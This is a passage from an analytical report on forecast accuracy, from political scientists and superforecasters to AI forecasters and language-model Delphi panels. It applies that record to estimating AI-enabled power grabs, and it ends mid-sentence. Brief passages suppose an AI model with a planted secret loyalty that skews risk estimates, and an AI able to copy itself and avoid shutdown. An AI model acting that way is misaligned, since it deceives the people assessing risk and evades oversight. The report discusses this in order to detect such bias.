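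Much of that lead may have come from how the forecasts were combined. When the project's forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. The simple average of the project's forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' forecasts. It is also unclear whether the analysts were specialists in the questions they answered. A reader commenting on the review points out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble.

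Technicalities and colleagues found only one study, unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. The forecasters were about 3% better. In the study the reviewers considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. The reviewers also suggest that experts with basic training and regular practice may match top forecasters, though they give this only a 33% chance of being true. Unless newer evidence shows a difference, organizers of a panel on power grabs have little reason to prefer superforecasters to specialists who have practiced forecasting, or the reverse.

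### Forecasts of damage to American democracy

Bright Line Watch has surveyed political scientists about US democracy since 2017, and its forecasts cover events closer to a power grab. The project invited Andrew Little, a political scientist at Berkeley, to examine those forecasts. Dartmouth's *Bright Line Watch Stands Sentry on Democracy* (2025) explains that Little had already argued that experts were too pessimistic about democratic erosion. John Carey, one of the project's directors, called Little's analysis "a good reality check."

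Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares forecasts with outcomes for 69 possible events that would have been bad for democracy, such as post-election violence that killed more than ten people. An average of 254 experts forecast each event. Their mean probability was 45%, but only 22% of the events happened. The gap was widest in the October 2024 survey, where the mean forecast was 44% and 11% of the events happened.

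Specialists in American politics made the best forecasts, but they still overstated the probabilities by almost 20 percentage points and had a Brier score just under 0.20. Specialists in international relations, comparative politics and political theory were somewhat more pessimistic and less accurate. People in other subfields, or outside political science, barely beat the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%. Experts who gave American democracy the lowest ratings also barely beat that score. Those who had answered ten or more of the surveys were relatively accurate.

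The Americanists may have scored better because they knew more about the subject, because they were temperamentally inclined to give lower probabilities, or both. When only 22% of events happen, anyone who gives lower probabilities across the board will tend to score better, even without knowing which events are more likely. Little's comparison of the subfields doesn't separate these explanations.

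It is also slightly uncertain whether "pessimism" is the right word for this error. Bright Line Watch asked about only nine neutral events, too few to show whether the experts overestimated bad events in particular or unlikely events in general. Survey organizers tend to ask about events that people fear, many of which never happen. An expert who took being asked about an event as a sign that it was a serious possibility would therefore also overestimate the chance of bad events.

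Individual forecasts were best calibrated at low probabilities. When experts gave an event less than a 10% chance, their mean forecast was 5%, and the events happened 3% of the time. When they gave 40% to 50%, events happened less than 25% of the time, and when they gave more than 90%, events happened 61% of the time. If these results carried over to power grabs, a forecast of 5% would need much less correction than a forecast of 45%.

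However, the 3% is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems. Hundreds of experts answered each question, so the analysis counts the same event hundreds of times. If 200 people give 5% to an event that doesn't happen, they add 200 forecasts to the comparison but only one outcome. With 69 events, a single surprise could have changed the figure noticeably.

### The correction for pessimism

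The experts were much better at ranking the events than at judging how likely they were. The middle row of this table follows from Little's other figures:

| Median forecast | Number of events | Number that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 40 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 13 | about 1 |
| Above 75% | 16 | 13 |

The indictment of Hunter Biden, President Joe Biden's son, was the only event forecast at below 50% that happened. Because the experts ranked the events roughly in order of likelihood, Little could improve their forecasts by fitting a curve that converts each stated probability into how often such events occurred. The curve leaves very high medians almost unchanged and lowers middling ones sharply.

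| | Brier score before correction | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median of all experts | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Taking the median helped less than one might expect from Tetlock's hedgehogs, whose errors canceled out. Most of the Bright Line Watch experts erred in the same direction, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Someone who had simply answered 22% to every question would also have scored 0.17, although nobody knew that figure beforehand. (Little writes that the raw individual forecasts were 13% better than always answering 50%, but a score of 0.20 would be 20% better.)

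The corrected score of 0.10 probably overstates how accurate the corrected forecasts would be for new events. Little appears to have fitted and scored the curve on the same 69 events, and describes no test on events held back from the fitting. A flexible curve will fit some chance patterns in its data that won't recur. Little also acknowledges that the outcomes are related to one another. Many of them depended on the results of a few elections, so the curve is based on fewer than 69 independent pieces of evidence. Fitting it to three of the four surveys and testing it on the fourth would give a fairer score.

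### What happened to the forecasts of November 2024

Little also applied the correction to nine forecasts about Donald Trump's second term. Three of them now have fairly clear answers.

- **The Senate parliamentarian is removed by June 30, 2025.** This didn't happen. The correction had lowered the forecast from 50% to 14%, which reduced the squared error from 0.25 to 0.02.
- **The Justice Department suspends at least one prosecution related to the 2020 election or January 6.** This happened on Trump's first day in office, when he ordered the attorney general to seek dismissal of the pending January 6 cases. The correction had barely changed a very high forecast, so it made almost no difference.
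- **The administration fires tens of thousands of civil servants.** Agencies dismissed about 25,000 probationary employees in early 2025, though courts ordered many of them reinstated. Any reduction in this forecast made it worse.

Two more depend on the wording. The administration prosecuted Letitia James, the Democratic attorney general of New York, but people may disagree about whether she counts as a "leading Democrat." The Federal Communications Commission revived complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations, which arguably falls short of challenging their licenses.

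The remaining four are a self-pardon, a board to review generals, the deportation of millions of people and an attempt by Trump to stay in power past January 2029. It is too early to conclude that any of these won't happen. The correction lowered the forecast for the board from 70% to 41%, which will have cut the squared error from 0.49 to 0.17 if Trump never creates one, or raised it from 0.09 to 0.35 if he does.

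So the correction clearly helped once, made little difference once and may have hurt once. This early count is also biased against the correction, which lowers forecasts and so helps mainly when an event doesn't happen. Most questions about such events will stay open until 2029, while a question about an event that does happen is settled as soon as it occurs.

Bright Line Watch still uses the correction, according to its report *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). The report also tracks 37 possible events on the forecasting platform Metaculus, and 11 of them (30%) had already happened by August 2026, with more than four months of the period left. These questions differ from the 69 that Little analyzed, and four of the 11 events had occurred before the platform listed them. The result is still a reason for caution, because a correction learned in years when most feared events did not happen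 will give forecasts that are too low if such events become more common, and an AI-enabled power grab would be most likely in such a period.

Forecasts can also be too low because forecasters overlook events that have already happened. Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or accept a civilian executive post, and a 13% chance that a firm that had donated to a group linked to the president would get a large government contract. Both had already happened, but most forecasters hadn't noticed that the facts met the resolution criteria. A hidden or gradual power grab would be even easier to miss.

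### Coups, mass killing and democratic breakdown

Forecasters of coups and mass killings have more past cases to study than Bright Line Watch does. The political scientist Jay Ulfelder published yearly coup forecasts and helped set up the Early Warning Project, in which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College assess the risk of new mass killings. The project has used both statistical models and expert opinion. In some of its surveys, participants see two countries at a time and choose the one more likely to suffer a mass killing. Researchers can use the resulting ranking to check whether experts identify the countries at highest risk, but not whether their probabilities are too high.

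Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) report accuracy scores for forecasts of genocide, a rare atrocity, but the scores are for a statistical model. They tested its forecasts for 2011–2015 and compared them with those of an expert network. The model identified between 33% and 50% of the countries where genocide occurred and correctly predicted no genocide in about 90% of the others. Its AUC was 0.81 or higher, so it had at least an 81% chance of ranking a randomly chosen country with a genocide above a randomly chosen country without one.

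Even a good ranking of countries by risk produces many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose that four countries out of 160 suffer a genocide. A model that flags half of them and 10% of the other countries will give two correct warnings and about 16 false ones, so only about one warning in nine will be right. For a panel that predicted power grabs equally well, the share of correct warnings would be even smaller, because power grabs are presumably rarer than genocides.

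Skill at ranking countries by coup risk might also not carry over to AI-enabled power grabs. A forecaster can do well on coups by knowing which governments are weak and which armies have rebelled before. Davidson and colleagues think an AI-enabled power grab could happen in an established democracy with advanced AI companies, and such a country would rank near the bottom of a list of coup risks.

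The Authoritarian Warning Survey asks political scientists a question closer to this report's subject: how likely American democracy is to break down in the next few years. Its accuracy is hard to judge because each survey can be checked against only one outcome in one country. If a panel says 15% and democracy survives, its Brier score is 0.02, which looks excellent. A panel that said 1% would score 0.0001. But survival is only slightly more likely under the second forecast (99% against 85%), so observing it gives little reason to believe one panel over the other. Repeating the survey every few months adds little evidence, because the forecast periods overlap.

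In July 2026, Bright Line Watch asked 568 political scientists what the American political system would be like in 2032. On average, they gave an 8% chance to a regime in which voters could not remove the leaders and nothing could effectively restrain them. Past forecasts below 10% were well calibrated, but that doesn't show this figure is reliable, because it is an average. If 80 of 100 experts say 0% and the other 20 say 40%, the average is 8%, but it comes entirely from the 40% forecasts, which are in the range where past forecasts were far too high.

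The same experts disagreed about the present. When asked to describe the United States in July 2026, 55% chose free and fair elections with moderate checks on those in power, and 41% chose unfair elections with weak checks. The two groups would therefore disagree about whether a 2024 forecast of unfair elections and weak checks by 2026 had come true.

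## How accurate forecasts about AI have been, and how accurate AI forecasters are

Political scientists have tended to overestimate the chance of damage to American democracy, while AI forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Estimating the chance of an AI-enabled power grab requires knowledge of both politics and AI, so it matters how large these errors are and whether anyone can identify the more accurate forecasters in advance.

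### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They estimated the chance of human extinction and other catastrophes, and forecast many smaller developments whose outcomes would be known sooner.

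*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated and forecast again. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so they also rewarded persuasive arguments and accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

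Experts and superforecasters ended far apart, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

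*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be embarrassed by the outcome. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were. The difference between their long-range and short-range forecasts only weakly supports the theory, because someone who sincerely believes that the danger begins only when AI surpasses humans would make the same forecasts.

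Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary reasons. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and another doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI.

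### Why eight more weeks of debate changed little

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a smaller group more time. It recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31. Over eight weeks, the skeptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

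Both groups expected AI to outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the skeptics giving this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. Their median probabilities of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics.

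Their starting points also differed. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. A panel on power grabs would probably divide similarly, because the case for expecting a takeover in a stable democracy is a multi-step theoretical argument, while the history of such countries suggests that takeovers are very rare.

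The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

Questions whose answers would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together are hard to find, for a mathematical reason. Someone who would move to 30% after one answer and 10% after the other, and thinks the two answers equally likely, should already be at 20%. If both groups give the same probability to each answer, neither should expect its average forecast to change, so neither should expect the gap to change. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the groups give different probabilities to its answers. In the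 2022 tournament, however, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that participants had given to the AI results that occurred:

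| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score would be 0.82 and the experts' 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. But all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to a single large surprise than to four independent ones.

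Both groups expected climate technology to progress faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had predicted faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect a general expectation of rapid change as much as knowledge of AI.

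Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favored the rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

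### What this means for weighting experts

Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about any long-run risk. This is a problem for every method that weights experts by short-run scores, including Cooke's classical model. If the scores are unrelated to experts' beliefs about the target question, weighting by them won't move the panel's answer in any consistent direction but will make it depend more on luck.

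Suppose five experts put the chance of a power grab at 0.1% and five others put it at 20%. Weighting them equally gives an estimate of about 10%. Now suppose the experts are weighted by their scores on calibration questions, only two get any weight, and those two count equally. If the scores are unrelated to views on power grabs, there is a 22% chance that both experts are skeptics and the estimate is 0.1%, a 22% chance that both are worried and it is 20%, and a 56% chance that there is one of each and it is still about 10%.

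The lack of a correlation doesn't prove that accurate short-run forecasters are no better at judging long-run risks. Thirty-eight questions may be too few to reveal a modest relationship. And if worried and unworried people make similar short-run forecasts, they will get similar scores whatever happens. An analyst would therefore need calibration questions on which the two groups disagree. They may disagree about what share of planted secret loyalties auditors will find, but probably not about next year's benchmark scores.

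Even when superforecasters and experts disagree, the outcome may be weak evidence of which group is more accurate. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome 99% and the experts 91%, which is almost no evidence for trusting the superforecasters more.

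### Forecasts made since 2022

People who follow AI closely have made some good short-range forecasts. The research group Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. Most had heard about the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of AI Digest, which ran it. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

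| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
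| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, though one was too high. Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were less accurate. Revenue was almost double its median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its own. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so here too, nobody could have used short-run scores to tell who was right about the longer term.

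Participants also predicted how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 30% chance that its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which it did. They gave 40% for persuasion, one of the skills that Davidson and colleagues consider useful for seizing power. OpenAI then dropped persuasion from its framework, so the question was never resolved. Forecasting questions about power grabs could fail in the same way if they depend on an AI company's own reports, and the company might itself be involved in the power grab.

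Over longer periods, forecasts of capabilities have been much too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had given a 7% chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027.

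Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had corrected this by the end of 2025, but other forecasters still expected too little progress. In a late 2025 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though a reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15.

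Todd's review isn't a random sample of forecasts, and it covers a period of unusually fast progress, which makes people who expected it look like better forecasters than they are. The review also includes a prediction that most forecasters got right, that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Of 69 predictions the State of AI Report made between 2018 and 2025, 33 (48%) came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. The report gave no probabilities, so this success rate is hard to judge. It would be impressive if each prediction had a 30% chance of coming true, but poor if each had an 80% chance.

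### Whether forecasts of power grabs are also too low

If forecasters underestimate what AI will be able to do, they may underestimate what people will do with it. Suppose a panel says there is a 30% chance that AI able to replace most soldiers and officials will exist by 2040, and the right figure is 60%. If the panel's other estimates are correct, its probability of a power grab will be half what it should be. If such AI arrived earlier than expected, there would also be less time to pass laws and develop audits, so an attempt would be more likely to succeed. Forecasters have underestimated not only benchmark results but also how much models could help someone make a weapon, and AI companies' revenue, which is a rough guide to how widely people use their systems.

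However, many people who give low probabilities of disaster already expect powerful AI. The skeptics in the 2023 debates gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Even if all of the 0.12% risk of catastrophe they estimated depended on powerful AI, being certain it would arrive by then would raise their estimate only to 0.13%. Correcting their capability forecasts would matter more for an earlier date such as 2040, because they would have been less sure of powerful AI by then.

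Errors about politics may also run in the other direction. The experts surveyed by Bright Line Watch gave harmful political events about twice the probability they should have. If a panel's probability for the AI capability were half what it should be, and its probability of a successful power grab given that capability were twice what it should be, the errors would cancel out. AI's small effect on employment so far is another reason to suspect that estimates of the risk may be too high, because armies and ministries may also take years to replace their staff with AI. But forecasters also overestimated public concern about AI, so anyone who counts on public alarm to stop a plotter may be underestimating the danger.

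The record therefore justifies moving forecasts of AI capabilities to earlier dates, particularly when they come from superforecasters. But nobody has measured the errors in forecasts of the political steps in a power grab, so there is no basis for multiplying a panel's final probability by a standard factor.

### AI systems as forecasters

Analysts can also ask AI systems for forecasts, which is much cheaper than asking a panel of people. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that keeps generating new questions about future events, so models can't have memorized the answers. Half the questions are about data series such as interest rates and share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

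Superforecasters answered one set of ForecastBench questions in July 2024. AI systems answer later sets, so the organizers adjust for differences in difficulty when they compare the two. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* emphasized that the superforecasters still led in April 2026. By July, several systems had caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, divides each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions. A test comparing their overall accuracy found no clear difference (p = 0.41), though this doesn't prove that there is none.

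Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts were two years old and that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. The point about working alone is reasonable, since teamwork improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's experiments. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus, where professional forecasters had beaten AI systems by a wide margin in every quarterly contest.

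That evidence has since weakened. In Metaculus's contests, humans and AI systems answer the same questions over the same period. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how far a team of the best AI systems finished behind a team of professionals:

| Contest | Points behind per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
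| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The last difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better, though four of them still beat every individual AI system. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, when AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, de Neufville thought they were close to human performance. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.)

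The best AI systems and the best people are therefore about equally accurate on the questions these contests use. The contests are less informative about questions without a market price. On ForecastBench's market questions, both humans and AI systems saw a market price from ten days before their forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found that none clearly beat the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

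ForecastBench's organizers also tested their own simple models with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. More advanced systems, which can search for information, would probably lose less without the price. But an analyst asking about the first AI-enabled power grab would have no well-informed market price to supply. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. But most useful questions about power grabs are conditional, and Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the abilities that researchers still need to test.

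### Delphi panels made of language models

In *Scalable Delphi* (February 2026), Lorenz and Fritz proposed replacing the members of a Delphi panel with language models. They give one model a different persona for each panelist, such as a malware engineer or an intelligence analyst, and also use a language model as the facilitator.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested a single round on questions with known answers. They showed five personas the scores of various AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked them to predict a missing score. Across three benchmarks, the two most advanced models were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other agents' scores. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the models lost most of their accuracy, so the models had relied on what they knew about those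 agents. Their ranges contained the true value between 39% and 80% of the time, and were too narrow or only moderately reliable, depending on the benchmark.

The researchers also used AI models to repeat three studies that had used human experts. On one set of questions about malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from a human panel's by an average of 5 percentage points, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The models did worse on longer-range forecasts. In a study of melting ice sheets, their median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human panel's, and the two models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

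A simulated panel is useful for finding badly written questions. In a study of ransomware, most personas misunderstood whether to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks or only those in which the victim paid. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the personas' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. Organizers of a human panel on power grabs could test their questions the same way before taking up the experts' time.

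Estimated probabilities of an AI-enabled power grab deserve less trust than predictions of missing benchmark scores. A missing score can be estimated from many similar scores, but forecasters have no completed AI-enabled power grabs from which to estimate the chance of one.

### How many experts a simulated panel contains

A hundred answers from language models may contain little more information than one. Suppose that all the answers have errors of the same typical size, and that the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The average of n answers is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

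n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 5 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, any number of their answers together give no more information than two independent answers. An analyst could estimate the correlation for a particular group of models by asking them about events that happened after their training ended and comparing their errors.

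Lorenz and Fritz did not calculate this correlation, but their ransomware study suggests that personas add little independence. In the first round, estimates differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and 4.8 points between models with the same persona. After the personas saw the group's feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models fell only to 4.4. In another test, replacing the specialist personas with five identical superforecasters changed the estimates by no more than 3 points, which suggests that the specialist personas gave the models little additional knowledge.

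Using models from different companies should help, but they can still share errors. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. Forecasts that follow the same price so closely aren't independent of each other. On power grabs, models from different companies will have learned from many of the same reports and essays, and may repeat their estimates.

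An analyst should therefore count a simulated panel as roughly one expert per underlying model, or fewer if the models' errors are similar. The analyst also shouldn't extremize the panel's forecast (move it closer to 0% or 100%), because its members have little separate evidence. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and the differences between underlying models, because the final answers agree too closely.

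### The conflict of interest

Davidson and colleagues worry that leaders of AI companies could use AI to seize power, and these companies also build the models that would estimate that risk. A company could train its model to give low estimates. If an executive had built a secret loyalty into the model, an obvious use for it would be to mislead the people assessing the risk. A good forecasting record would not rule this out, because the model could answer every other question accurately.

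An analyst can partly check whether models favour their own developers by asking models from several companies, and preferably several countries, about a power grab by the leader of each company. If every model gave its own developer's leader a lower probability than the other companies' models did, the analyst would have reason to discount the models' forecasts about their own developers. Agreement between the models wouldn't prove that they were unbiased, because they might have learned the same assumptions from the same texts.

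Human experts also have conflicts of interest. Some work for AI companies, and others raise money to study the dangers of AI. But organizers of a human panel can choose members with opposing interests, whereas all personas run on one model come from the same developer.

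## Published estimates of AI-enabled power grabs

No structured panel of people or language models seems to have published a probability for an AI-enabled power grab. Panels have estimated the chance of broader events, and a few individuals have guessed at the chance of a power grab itself.

The closest panel estimates come from Saeri and colleagues, whose Delphi included "power centralization", and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers large democracies turning authoritarian. Davidson gave a personal estimate for the United States on AXRP. In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, members of a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI gave estimates of between 2% and 20% for the chance that a company head uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI systems don't themselves take over. Forecasting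 platforms also have questions on US democracy, and *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post, lists their forecasts for March 5, 2026.

| Event | Horizon | Condition | Estimate | Respondents and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven concentration of power causes catastrophic harm | 2030 | No new AI-specific safeguards | 18% | AI experts, mean after a three-round Delphi (Saeri and colleagues) |
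| At least two of eight large democracies become authoritarian | 2040 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | About 25% | Median AI expert in a survey (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| AI-enabled coup in the United States | None given | None | 10% | Davidson's own guess (AXRP) |
| Company head uses AI to become dictator | None given | No takeover by AI | 2–20% | Range of team members' guesses (AI Futures Project) |
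| Fewer than 25 people control the future | None given | Superintelligence this century that obeys its controllers | 23% | One writer's model and gut estimates (nonplus) |
| US leaders can't be voted out and face no real checks | 2032 | None | 8% | Mean of 568 political scientists (Bright Line Watch) |
| The Economist Intelligence Unit stops classing the US as a democracy | Before 2030 | None | 17% | Metaculus forecasters, March 5, 2026 |
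| Donald Trump keeps executive power | Past 2028 | None | 3% | Metaculus forecasters, March 5, 2026 |

The estimates from Davidson, the AI Futures Project and nonplus come closest to describing an AI-enabled power grab, and all of them are personal guesses. The estimates with many respondents describe something else, so averaging the column would produce a number with no clear meaning.

### The Delphi estimate of power centralization

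Saeri and colleagues described power centralization to their experts as an AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to unequal benefits and greater inequality. A company could cause this by dominating several industries, without anyone seizing a government. But a coup in one medium-sized country might kill few people and fall short of the global collapse of democracy, which the study's severity scale gives as an example of catastrophe.

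The experts' average fell from 18% to 11% when they assumed that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The 95% confidence interval around the 18% average, 12% to 25%, reflects how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts. It does not account for errors that all the experts share. The experts disagreed more about power centralization than about risks with clear precedents, such as cybercrime.

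Even so, when the researchers asked everyone on the panel to choose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%).

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions in each survey wave. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimate probabilities or quantities, and many explain their reasoning in writing. Earlier waves covered robotics, the economy, geopolitics and AI research. The ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered major risks.

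Many of its questions assume a particular rate of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Comparing answers across scenarios gives a rough idea of how much risk forecasters attribute to faster progress. For example, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

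The question closest to power grabs was how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian, as classified by the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Two of them, China and Russia, already are. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) would become authoritarian too, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

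This is a forecast of democratic backsliding from any cause. It would count a prime minister who took over the courts with the help of party loyalists and the police, without using AI. The forecast is conditional on how capable AI has become, not on how anyone uses it. Some forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression, but these tools could also help a government erode democracy gradually with the support of a large party.

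The question would also miss many power grabs. A takeover in one country would bring the total to three, and the 25% estimate is for four or more. A company executive who controlled officials through secretly loyal AI might leave elections and courts formally in place, and the country might keep its democratic rating. Davidson considers China and Russia to be at especially high risk of an AI-enabled executive coup, but a coup in either country wouldn't raise the total because both are already counted.

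Converting the 25% into a probability for a single country requires an assumption about how the eight democracies' chances of becoming authoritarian are related. If the chances were equal and independent, a 12% chance for each country would give 25% for two or more and 6% for three or more, close to the experts' answers. The chance of at least one would then be 64%. But rapid AI progress would affect all eight countries, so their chances are probably not independent. If they could become authoritarian only in groups of two or more, the chance of at least one would be 25%.

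The published figures do imply a minimum, if one treats the medians as a single person's beliefs. They give a 20% chance of exactly two new authoritarian states and a 5% chance of three or more, so the average probability per country must be at least:

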